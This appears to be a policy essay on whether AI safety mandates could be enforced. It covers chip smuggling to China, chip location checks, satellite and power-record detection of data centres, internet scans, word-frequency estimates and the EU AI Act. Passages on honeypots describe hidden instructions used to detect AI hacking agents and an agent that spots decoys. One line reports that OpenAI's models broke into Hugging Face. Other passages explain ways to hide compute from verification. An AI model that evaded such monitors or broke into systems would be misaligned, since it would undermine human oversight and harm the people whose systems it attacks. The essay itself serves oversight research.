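The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an earlier estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its median estimate was that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk then extended the figures to 2025. Epoch AI compares them with its own (90 per cent ranges are in brackets).

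| Year and estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The agreement among these estimates is weaker support than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS assumptions about dealers. Still, Epoch AI's two rows show that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds in a year while their total computing power tripled, because smugglers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A crate that customs officers miss therefore tends to carry more computing power than it would have a year earlier.

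### The missing servers from Malaysia

Trade records provide a way to check for smuggling without relying on prosecutors or reporters. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The analysis was published on 17 September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

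CFC investigators looked for gas that left one country but never arrived in the next. The server trade shows the opposite discrepancy, with $3.2 billion of servers arriving in China that were not declared as exports from Malaysia. This fits the incentives, since an importer in China has little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, but an exporter in Malaysia who declares them may have to explain where they are going.

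If all the missing servers held AI chips at the prices in the Supermicro case, they would contain about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. At black-market prices, the same money would have bought perhaps half as many. Some of the gap may also have an innocent explanation, because customs services do not always treat goods in transit the same way and not every server contains a restricted chip. But the comparison misses chips that entered China under another description. CNAS cites reports of shipments labelled as tea or toys.

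Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $3.4 million two years earlier. Much of this probably equipped real data centres, and that legitimate demand makes smuggling harder to spot because a large order from Malaysia no longer looks unusual.

Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025, and its customs service has made at least two seizures under the new rules. In June 2026 officers at Kuala Lumpur airport found 72 servers declared as computer components and worth S$16.7 million (about US$13 million), according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports the second seizure, of servers listed in the shipping papers as electric components. Together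 the two seizures were worth less than 2 per cent of the average yearly gap in the trade records.

### Prosecutions and black-market prices

American prosecutors have described methods much like those the CFC smugglers used. The table draws on Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Much of what the table lists is alleged.

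| Case | Sum named by prosecutors | Alleged disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion sold, $510 million of it traced to China | A front company, unmarked boxes and dummy servers |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | $300 million | Papers naming Malaysia or Singapore as the destination |
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million, including attempted exports | Chips declared as "adapter modules" |
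| Janford Realtor, Florida | $3.9 million in payments from China | A buyer posing as an estate agency |

Dennis puts the total for these cases at about $974 million, counting only $510 million from the first. But the total mixes the value of goods with payments received, and includes some chips that agents stopped. The Florida group, for example, exported 400 older A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand before agents intercepted another 50 H200s.

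The Supermicro indictment describes how inspections can fail. In August 2025 the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. In December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, a recording allegedly shows a Taiwanese broker and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another. The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and faces sentencing in September 2027. A co-founder of Supermicro has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant is at large. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

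In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people. The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers containing B300s, one of Nvidia's newest chips, entered China.

Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips sell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One dealer charged $103 million for about 2,000 chips that the manufacturer would have sold for $50 million. Another sold 4,800 for $230 million, a mark-up of only 28 per cent. By comparison, smuggled CFC-12 sold in the US for at least six times its price abroad.

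The lower mark-up on chips makes seizures a stronger threat. A smuggler who sells chips for 1.5 to 2 times what he paid would stop making money if customs seized 33 to 50 per cent of them, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for CFCs in America. These figures leave out transport, bribes and the risk of a prison sentence of up to 20 years for breaking the export law. But the Malaysian seizures suggest that customs catches far less than a third of smuggled chips.

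Each shipment can also be worth a great deal. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $31,000 per chip. That equals the value of about 65 small cylinders of CFC-12 at the European black-market price of $35 a kilogram. Smugglers can therefore afford front companies and convincing paperwork. CNAS estimated that three reported cases earned smugglers about $140 million in profit, more than twice the annual enforcement budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls.

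The mark-up shows that the controls raised costs for at least some Chinese buyers. Raising costs for people running banned models is part of what a mandate would need chip controls to do. But a Financial Times report from September 2024, which CNAS cites, found that renting Nvidia chips cost less in China than in the US, possibly because many small cloud companies were competing for customers with chips they already had.

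### The rules in December 2026

Until recently, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries, so they did not have to smuggle them. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, but the chips need not have been in China.

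A new Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to close this gap. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing to a company with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social networks are exempt.

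The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because someone might divert them. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The licence requirement addresses a weakness in the controls that the Los Angeles case showed, where prosecutors said the listed destinations needed no licence at the time. But it may push smugglers to another country, as HFC smugglers moved to Romania when Poland and Bulgaria tightened their checks. The Commerce Department has reserved the power to add countries to the list.

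The remote-access rule is closer to an AI mandate than the other export controls. It requires data centres to identify their customers and those customers' owners, and a mandate could similarly require them to find out which models their customers run.

Congress is considering further measures on AI chips. The office of Senator Warner (2026) reported in May that the Senate had passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, but the House had not yet acted. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed tighter limits on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

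Six days later RIA Novosti (2026), the Russian state news agency, reported on a defence bill that House Republicans had just published. The bill would bar all licences to export the most advanced chips to companies in China and several other countries, and cap shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at half the volume sold to users in the US. If sales of the capped chips follow the distribution of AI computing power overall, China could receive several times its present share before reaching the cap. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 per cent in China, including what China makes itself.

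### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, another bill that members of Congress want in the defence package, would require a way to verify whether exported chips have been diverted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable methods, including inspections of the buyer's site, certificates from an American operator and location checks by "ping". The Commerce Department would choose among them.

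In a ping check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, and in optical fibre it covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds / 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so he cannot make a chip seem nearer to the server than it is.

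This would defeat the sticker trick, because a dummy server cannot sign with the key of a chip that has gone to China, and the key cannot be transferred with a hair dryer the way a sticker can. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia privately told the bill's House sponsor that tracking was technically feasible.

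The check can fail if someone extracts a chip's key, because a computer in Malaysia can then reply in place of a chip in China. A slow network can make legally located chips look suspicious, since a reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from either Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen. Timing also can't easily distinguish a legal data centre in northern Vietnam from an illegal one across the Chinese border. Putting more servers close to the chips would help more with slow networks than with borders.

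A smuggler's easiest response would be to disconnect the chip. This would hide the chip's location but still reveal which buyer could no longer account for it. CNAS suggests requiring foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China as a condition for importing more. That would worry an established cloud company, but a front company that planned only one large order could ignore it.

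A failed check would not stop the chip from working either. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, the bill does not require any mechanism that could disable a chip. This answers part of the objection that the law would put a "kill switch" in American products. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law still considers location checks unreliable and ineffective at scale, and warns that they could give attackers a way in. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip whose government back door had a serious flaw. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that the chip industry's trade association also calls the required features costly and unproven, but that Nvidia has developed technology that could meet some of the requirements.

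The choice of method may matter more than whether the bill passes. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee approved in March allows the department to rely on "periodic" inspections. A buyer who knows the inspection date has time to bring in dummies. The department would also have up to a year after the law passed to impose any requirement, and until then smugglers could keep buying chips without one.

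### What chip controls could do for a mandate

Few companies control the supply of AI chips, which gives regulators one great advantage they lacked with CFCs. Factories in several countries could make CFCs cheaply, but Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a regulator could reach most of it by dealing with five companies.

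Controls on the supply of chips could therefore make large training runs difficult for a developer that refused to meet a safety standard. Someone who needed 50,000 chips and bought them from dealers in lots of 250 would have to make 200 purchases without attracting attention. A company that wanted to run a banned model for millions of customers would face the same difficulty, because it would also need many chips. It would have to advertise as well, though regulators would still need to find its data centre.

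The Chinese case shows the limits of chip controls. Smugglers seem to have supplied as much computing power as a leading American developer had, although it is spread among many owners, and two alleged schemes account for most of the known total. Even if only a few per cent of world supply is smuggled, one determined developer can still train a large model when a single smuggling ring supplies most of those chips. To enforce a mandate, regulators should therefore worry less about total leakage than about the largest number of chips any one buyer can collect.

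Chip controls would do almost nothing about small models. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3 per cent of the world's total, about 22 million were in use at the end of 2025. About 6 million belonged to owners other than the five largest companies. A ban on new sales would leave all these chips working until they wore out or became too slow to be worth the electricity.

Small models also don't need one of these chips. A fraudster who generates ten million tokens a month could run a stripped model with 8 billion parameters on a gaming computer. At 50 tokens a second, a plausible speed for such a machine, a month's output would take about 56 hours. Location checks on data-centre chips would not detect him, and customs officers could not stop him because he already owns the computer.

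As software improves, the controls will also cover fewer dangerous tasks. Suppose a dangerous task takes 10,000 chips today and the computing it needs falls threefold each year. After two years it would take about 1,100 chips, and after four years about 120, fewer than many of China's dealers handle in a single order. A regulator could lower the threshold, but would then have to supervise many more chip owners, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

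## Does AI leave traces that could be monitored worldwide?

Scientists could detect secret production of CFC-11 because the gas spread through the whole atmosphere, lasted for decades, stood out against a steady background and reached stations that its producers did not control. None of the traces that AI leaves has all four properties. Its computers use power and give off heat, its servers respond to requests over the internet, and its models write text and sometimes attack other computers.

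### Large data centres

The largest data centres are the easiest to find. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its public catalogue of AI data centres lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts usually learn of a site from news reports or permits and then look for these features in satellite images.

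The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much computing a site can do, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

power for computers = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / overhead.

Analysts estimated the capacity of a Google data centre in Omaha at 210.5 megawatts (MW) from its seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The water flow listed in a permit gives a similar figure of 212 MW. The method goes wrong when analysts misidentify the equipment. They once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size.

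Outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity without the owner's cooperation. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and public documents that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia had up to 286 MW of power for AI computers. The campus had less than a tenth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

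Satellite images are also good for checking what a company says about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but in August they still looked unfinished from space.

Finding an unknown site is much harder, because many data centres look like any other large building. Searching a whole country would also be expensive. A single set of commercial images covering China would cost about $144 million at $15 per square kilometre, the lowest price FAS gives. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres wide, so they can show cleared land but not cooling fans.

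Public catalogues of AI data centres are incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reported in July that Epoch AI had identified the buildings that held 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Coverage has grown since. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported 27 per cent in August, and Epoch AI's own estimate for 3 December was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. These later figures are shares of computing power, not chips, so they are not strictly comparable with the first. Epoch AI prioritises large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so most of the missing chips are probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has catalogued.

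The chips' owners are easier to identify than their locations. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent, to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit is not very reassuring, since it exceeds the number of chips that smugglers are thought to have moved into China by the end of 2025.

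### How the signs fade

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it draws about 10 MW and needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the US, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building would look odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

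Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The figure of 10,000 rests on a single test, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW but missed every smaller one, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Intelligence agencies may do better. Some large sites are also harder to spot. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

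Electricity records provide a separate clue, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW, so a steady load of 10 MW would not prove that a site was running AI. Investigators also need the utility's help to see the records, and a hostile government could refuse that help.

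Some data centres will not appear in those records. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177,000 MW of planned gas generation that data centres would use as their own supply. But gas turbines are hard to hide, and outsiders have detected a violation without the operator's help. In spring 2025, photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35 turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, where, according to FAS, the company had permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and 12 were visible that October.

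Thermal images can show whether a finished site is working. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish features 3.5 metres across. DataCentreNews UK reports the company's claim that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. The heat would not show whether the chips were running AI, or which model.

Operators can also disperse the heat. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calculate how much a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed would warm the water above it:

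temperature rise = heat released / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing).

Releasing 200 MW of heat into a sea current 100 metres wide, moving at 0.17 metres a second, would warm the water by about 0.3°C if the heat mixed to a depth of ten metres. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by at least that much. CFC-11 could be detected even after it spread around the world because it has no natural source, but heat becomes harder to distinguish from natural variation as it spreads.

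An underwater AI cluster would be easier to spot during construction than once finished, because only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and they normally broadcast their positions. Repairs would also attract attention. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100 chips, training was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours, and many common repairs require someone to handle the equipment. Teague and colleagues therefore consider a mine or an ordinary-looking factory a more likely hiding place.

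### Combining several methods

Several weak methods can add up to a strong one if they fail for different reasons. When their misses are independent,

chance of detection = 1 − (m₁ × m₂ × m₃),

where each m is the chance that one method misses the site. As an illustration, say that satellite images reveal 60 per cent of hidden sites, power records 60 per cent and tip-offs from staff 25 per cent. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.75, or 12 per cent, and detect 88 per cent.

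The methods are unlikely to miss sites independently of one another, because an operator who puts the chips in a mine and generates his own electricity can hide from both satellites and power records. In the worst case, power records reveal only sites that satellites also find, and the three methods together detect 1 − 0.4 × 0.75, or 70 per cent. The sites they miss would probably belong to the most determined violators.

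Adding methods also produces more false alarms. For example, ten hidden sites might stand among 10,000 ordinary industrial buildings, with each method wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the ordinary ones. If the methods' misses and false alarms were independent, investigators who followed up every flag would find about nine hidden sites but also visit about 590 ordinary buildings. If they visited only buildings flagged by at least two methods, they would visit about 12 ordinary buildings but find only about five hidden sites. The real number of ordinary buildings flagged twice would be higher than 12, because some, such as cold-storage warehouses, both have large cooling units and draw steady power.

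### What a treaty would have to find

Whether 10,000 H100-equivalents is a low enough detection limit depends on what the rules forbid. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which set numerical limits. The maximum number of calculations allowed in training a model ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a plausible rate for training, then 1,000 of them would reach the lowest limit in

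10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

A site too small for satellites to find reliably could therefore break the strictest limit within a month. Reaching the loosest limit, 10²⁷ calculations, would take 10,000 H100s almost eight years, so a developer who wanted to break it sooner would need a much larger site, which would be easier to see. The proposal with the strictest limit would also monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, which no satellite could find.

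A developer could also split a training run across many sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 chips at 20 sites, each drawing about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes. They expect a state could afford this even if splitting the work raised the cost by 30 per cent. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the treaty began. The chips already in circulation would be the difficult part, as equipment already in use was with CFCs.

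Baker and colleagues propose six ways to verify an agreement. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. These mainly help at sites that inspectors already know about. To find hidden sites, inspectors would depend more on the other three: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement. Such a system would resemble weapons inspection more than atmospheric monitoring, because it would need informants or access to sites.

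### Scanning the internet

Internet scans can find much smaller computers. Anyone can send a short message to public internet addresses and see which ones reply as an AI server would. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a joint search with Censys, an internet-scanning company, for computers running Ollama, a program that installs a model with a single command. Over 293 days, the scans found 175,108 exposed servers in 130 countries.

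About 23,000 of these servers produced most of the activity, which was measured by how often the scanner detected each server. A server that was always online would therefore count as very active even if nobody used it. More than a third of the servers appeared only once. Some home computers may have been counted twice because their internet addresses change.

At least 201 servers, about 0.1 per cent, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number is probably higher, because the scans could capture only the instructions servers disclosed. The count is also a poor measure of stripped models, which do not need such instructions.

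The bigger weakness is that scans find only careless operators. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so a scan can find a server only if its owner has changed that setting and left it open to strangers. A criminal can stay hidden by keeping the default, which is easier than hiding CFC-11 would have been for the factories in Shandong.

Finding an exposed server may not reveal who runs it. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16 to 19 per cent of the servers, depending on the method, and more than half were on telecom networks, which include home internet providers. Scans can still help warn owners that strangers could use their servers to write spam at their expense. They also show which models are most widespread. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 ranked first, second and third however the researchers counted.

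### Traces in published text

Word counts are the closest equivalent to atmospheric monitoring, because they can be used to estimate total AI use without anyone reporting it. AI models use certain words more often than human authors do. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues looked for sudden changes in the vocabulary of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5 per cent of those from 2024 (*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, 2025).

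A later method gives higher estimates. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, give the example of the word "these". In December 2025 it appeared in 50 per cent of the abstracts they studied, but the trend from before ChatGPT predicted only 33 per cent. If β is the share of abstracts written with AI help, then

observed rate = (1 − β) × human rate + β × AI rate.

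Nobody knows the AI rate, but it cannot exceed 100 per cent, so β must be at least

(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 25 per cent.

Counting abstracts that contain any of a large set of such words brings this minimum closer to the true share, because almost every text written with AI help contains at least one of them. By this method, 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of full papers showed signs of AI help in December 2025. In simulations where the true share was known, the method was accurate to within two percentage points. Estimates for 2025 ranged from 28 per cent of papers from the UK to 85 per cent of those from South Korea.

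Like CFC-11, published text spreads far from its source and lasts, which helps with monitoring. But the word patterns that suggest AI use are becoming less steady. Thelwall (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, found that some words associated with AI became less common between 2024 and 2025 while others kept rising. People may also copy AI's style or deliberately avoid it. Estimates also depend on which words are counted. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) estimates AI use at 72 per cent for 2026 with one way of choosing the words and 81 per cent with another.

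The equation has a single AI rate for all models, safe and unsafe, which is the main problem for a mandate. If stripped models wrote 1 per cent of papers and used some word 10 percentage points more often than other models, the word's overall rate would rise by only 0.1 points. In a sample of 100,000 papers, the rate of a word that appears in half of them typically varies by about 0.16 points through chance alone. The rise would be too small to distinguish from this variation, and new models and changing habits would make it even harder to detect.

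Identifying the model behind a single text works better, but not for closely related models. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier told five well-known chatbots apart with 97.1 per cent accuracy. Across four sizes of one Qwen model, accuracy fell to 59.8 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether five leading models could name the source of a text without a list of candidates. The three that were best at recognising AI writing attributed almost every text by the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Claude. Stripped copies would probably be just as hard to spot this way as in audits of hosted services.

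Fraudulent messages and malicious code also rarely end up in a public archive where researchers could count their words.

### Decoys, attacks and incidents

An attacker has to contact his target, so some evidence of the attack ends up on a computer he does not control. Defenders exploit this with decoy servers called honeypots. *Optional Traps* (2026) explains that a decoy has no real users, so any contact with it is suspicious.

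A decoy can sometimes reveal that the attacker is an AI agent. Researchers hide instructions in it that a language model may obey but an ordinary hacking program would ignore, and they measure how quickly the attacker replies. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) also tries to identify the model and the software around it. Other researchers use decoys to study attacks on AI servers. For *OllamaDrama* (2026), researchers imitated exposed Ollama servers at four points on two networks.

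Decoys could be used to estimate the total number of attacks if attackers chose their targets at random. With 1,000 decoys among 10 million similar servers, 50 recorded attacks would imply about 500,000 in all. But skilled attackers choose their victims, and some can recognise a decoy. *Say Shibboleth* cites an AI hacking agent that correctly identified 97 per cent of common decoys when its instructions listed the signs, and 19 per cent when they did not. Developers also train models to resist hidden instructions, which makes the models safer to use but weakens one way of detecting them.

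Identifying the model would not settle whether it was legal, because someone may have tricked a certified model into attacking.

Investigators can learn more from a successful attack. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a Microsoft report from October 2026 on a large state campaign that used an AI hacking system called ARTEX to compromise a software supply chain. But such reports cover only attacks that someone noticed and chose to disclose.

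Public collections such as the AI Incident Database cover other kinds of harm, mostly from news reports. Like the records of CFC seizures, they depend on who chooses to report. Comparing two lists can give a rough estimate of the total, including incidents that both missed. If one has 200 incidents, another has 150 and 30 appear on both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 30, or 1,000. This assumes the lists are independent. If both draw on the same newspapers, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

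Many harms would never appear on either list. A fraud victim may not know that AI wrote the messages, and a person who asks a model at home how to make a weapon leaves no public trace unless he acts on the answer.

### Who could do the monitoring?

Non-profit groups and universities already do much of this work without special access. Epoch AI and FAS study data centres, and researchers at Tübingen and Sheffield count words to look for signs of AI use. SentinelLABS and Censys can scan the internet, but both are commercial security operations. None of them publishes a regular estimate of how much AI use would break a safety mandate, and the available signals would not support one.

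The independence of Epoch AI and FAS also has limits, because they rely on images from companies that operate under government licences, and a government could restrict what those companies sell. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has its own satellite analysts, and FAS suggests including satellite imagery in future AI agreements. An international agency for AI could add chip records from its members and protected reports from whistleblowers. The agency would need money from several countries to avoid the dependence on US budgets that threatens the monitoring of CFCs.

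The table compares the traces of AI with CFC-11.

| Trace | Spreads from its source? | Lasts? | Stands out from the background? | Beyond the operator's control? | What it could reveal | What would stay dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 in the air | Worldwide | Decades | Yes | Yes | Total emissions | Very small sources |
| Buildings and cooling equipment | No, but visible from space | While the site stands | Mostly, above about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Partly | Large training sites and large hosted services | Small, buried or disguised sites, and which model runs |
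| Heat | Only nearby | Only while chips run | At large sites on land | Partly | Whether a known site is working | Small or dispersed sites, and what they compute |
| Electricity records | Only through the grid | As long as the utility keeps them | Not from other steady users | No, if the site makes its own power | Large, constant loads | Sites with their own power, and small ones |
| Replies to internet scans | Worldwide, if the server is open | Often briefly | Yes | No | Careless operators | Private computers and protected servers |
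| Words in published text | Worldwide | Yes | Less clearly each year | Partly | Total AI use in public writing | Which model wrote it, and all private messages |
| Contact with decoys | Only to chosen targets | In the decoy's logs | Yes | Partly | Untargeted attacks | Targeted attacks, fraud and private advice |
| Attack and incident records | Only to victims | Yes | Often not | Mostly | Harm that people notice and report | Unnoticed harm, and harm nobody links to AI |

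## Which AI mandates could be enforced, and how much leakage could they bear?

Monitoring would miss most small-scale use of unsafe AI, so any mandate would have to work despite some leakage. The amount of leakage it could bear depends on the kind of harm.

Each tonne of CFC-11 does about as much harm to the ozone layer as the next, so preventing 80 per cent of emissions brings roughly 80 per cent of the benefit. The Montreal Protocol could therefore succeed while smugglers moved thousands of tonnes a year.

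Some AI harms work the same way. If a mandate stopped 80 per cent of AI-written spam, people would receive about 80 per cent less of it. Stopping 80 per cent of the spammers might achieve much less, because each remaining spammer can send five times as many messages for a few extra dollars, whereas a smuggler has to buy more CFC-12 to sell more.

### When one use is enough

Other harms need only one user, such as someone who releases a pathogen with an AI model's help. If each of n independent users has a chance q of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one is

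1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Users of the banned version | q = 0.0001 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.6% |

A mandate that cut the number of users from 1,000 to 100 would have 10 per cent leakage. A disaster would then be unlikely at the lower risk (first column) but still more likely than not at the higher risk (second column). To keep the chance of a disaster at 1 per cent, a government could tolerate 100 users at the lower risk but only one at the higher risk, which is 0.1 per cent leakage.

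The mandate might still be worthwhile in the second case, because the expected number of disasters falls from ten to one. If each disaster did the same damage, cutting users by 90 per cent would prevent 90 per cent of the expected damage, just as with CFCs. The chance of at least one disaster matters most when even one would be so bad that no government could accept it.

The formula also assigns every user the same risk, but most people who obey a mandate were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 users each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the other 990 each have a one in 100,000 chance. If the mandate stops 900 of the low-risk users and none of the dangerous ones, leakage is again 10 per cent, but the chance of a disaster falls only from 40.7 to 40.2 per cent.

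### Developers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which has taken effect in stages since 2024, comes closest to a mandate on developers, though it sets no test that every model must pass. It requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Most do this by following a voluntary code of practice.

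The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that line. Lighter duties, mostly documentation, apply to general-purpose models above about 10²³ calculations. Companies should find it fairly easy to tell whether their models are covered, according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*

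So far the number of targets has been manageable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Mills dates the requests to 1 September 2026, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler is the more direct source, as a lawyer whose firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office.

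Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* sets out. But its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, little more than one for each company that received a request. A report by the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

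With so few staff, the AI Office depends heavily on what companies disclose. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the EU learned of it from a company blog post, as a member of the European Parliament complained in a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing use and test results. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may reveal more than another questionnaire would.

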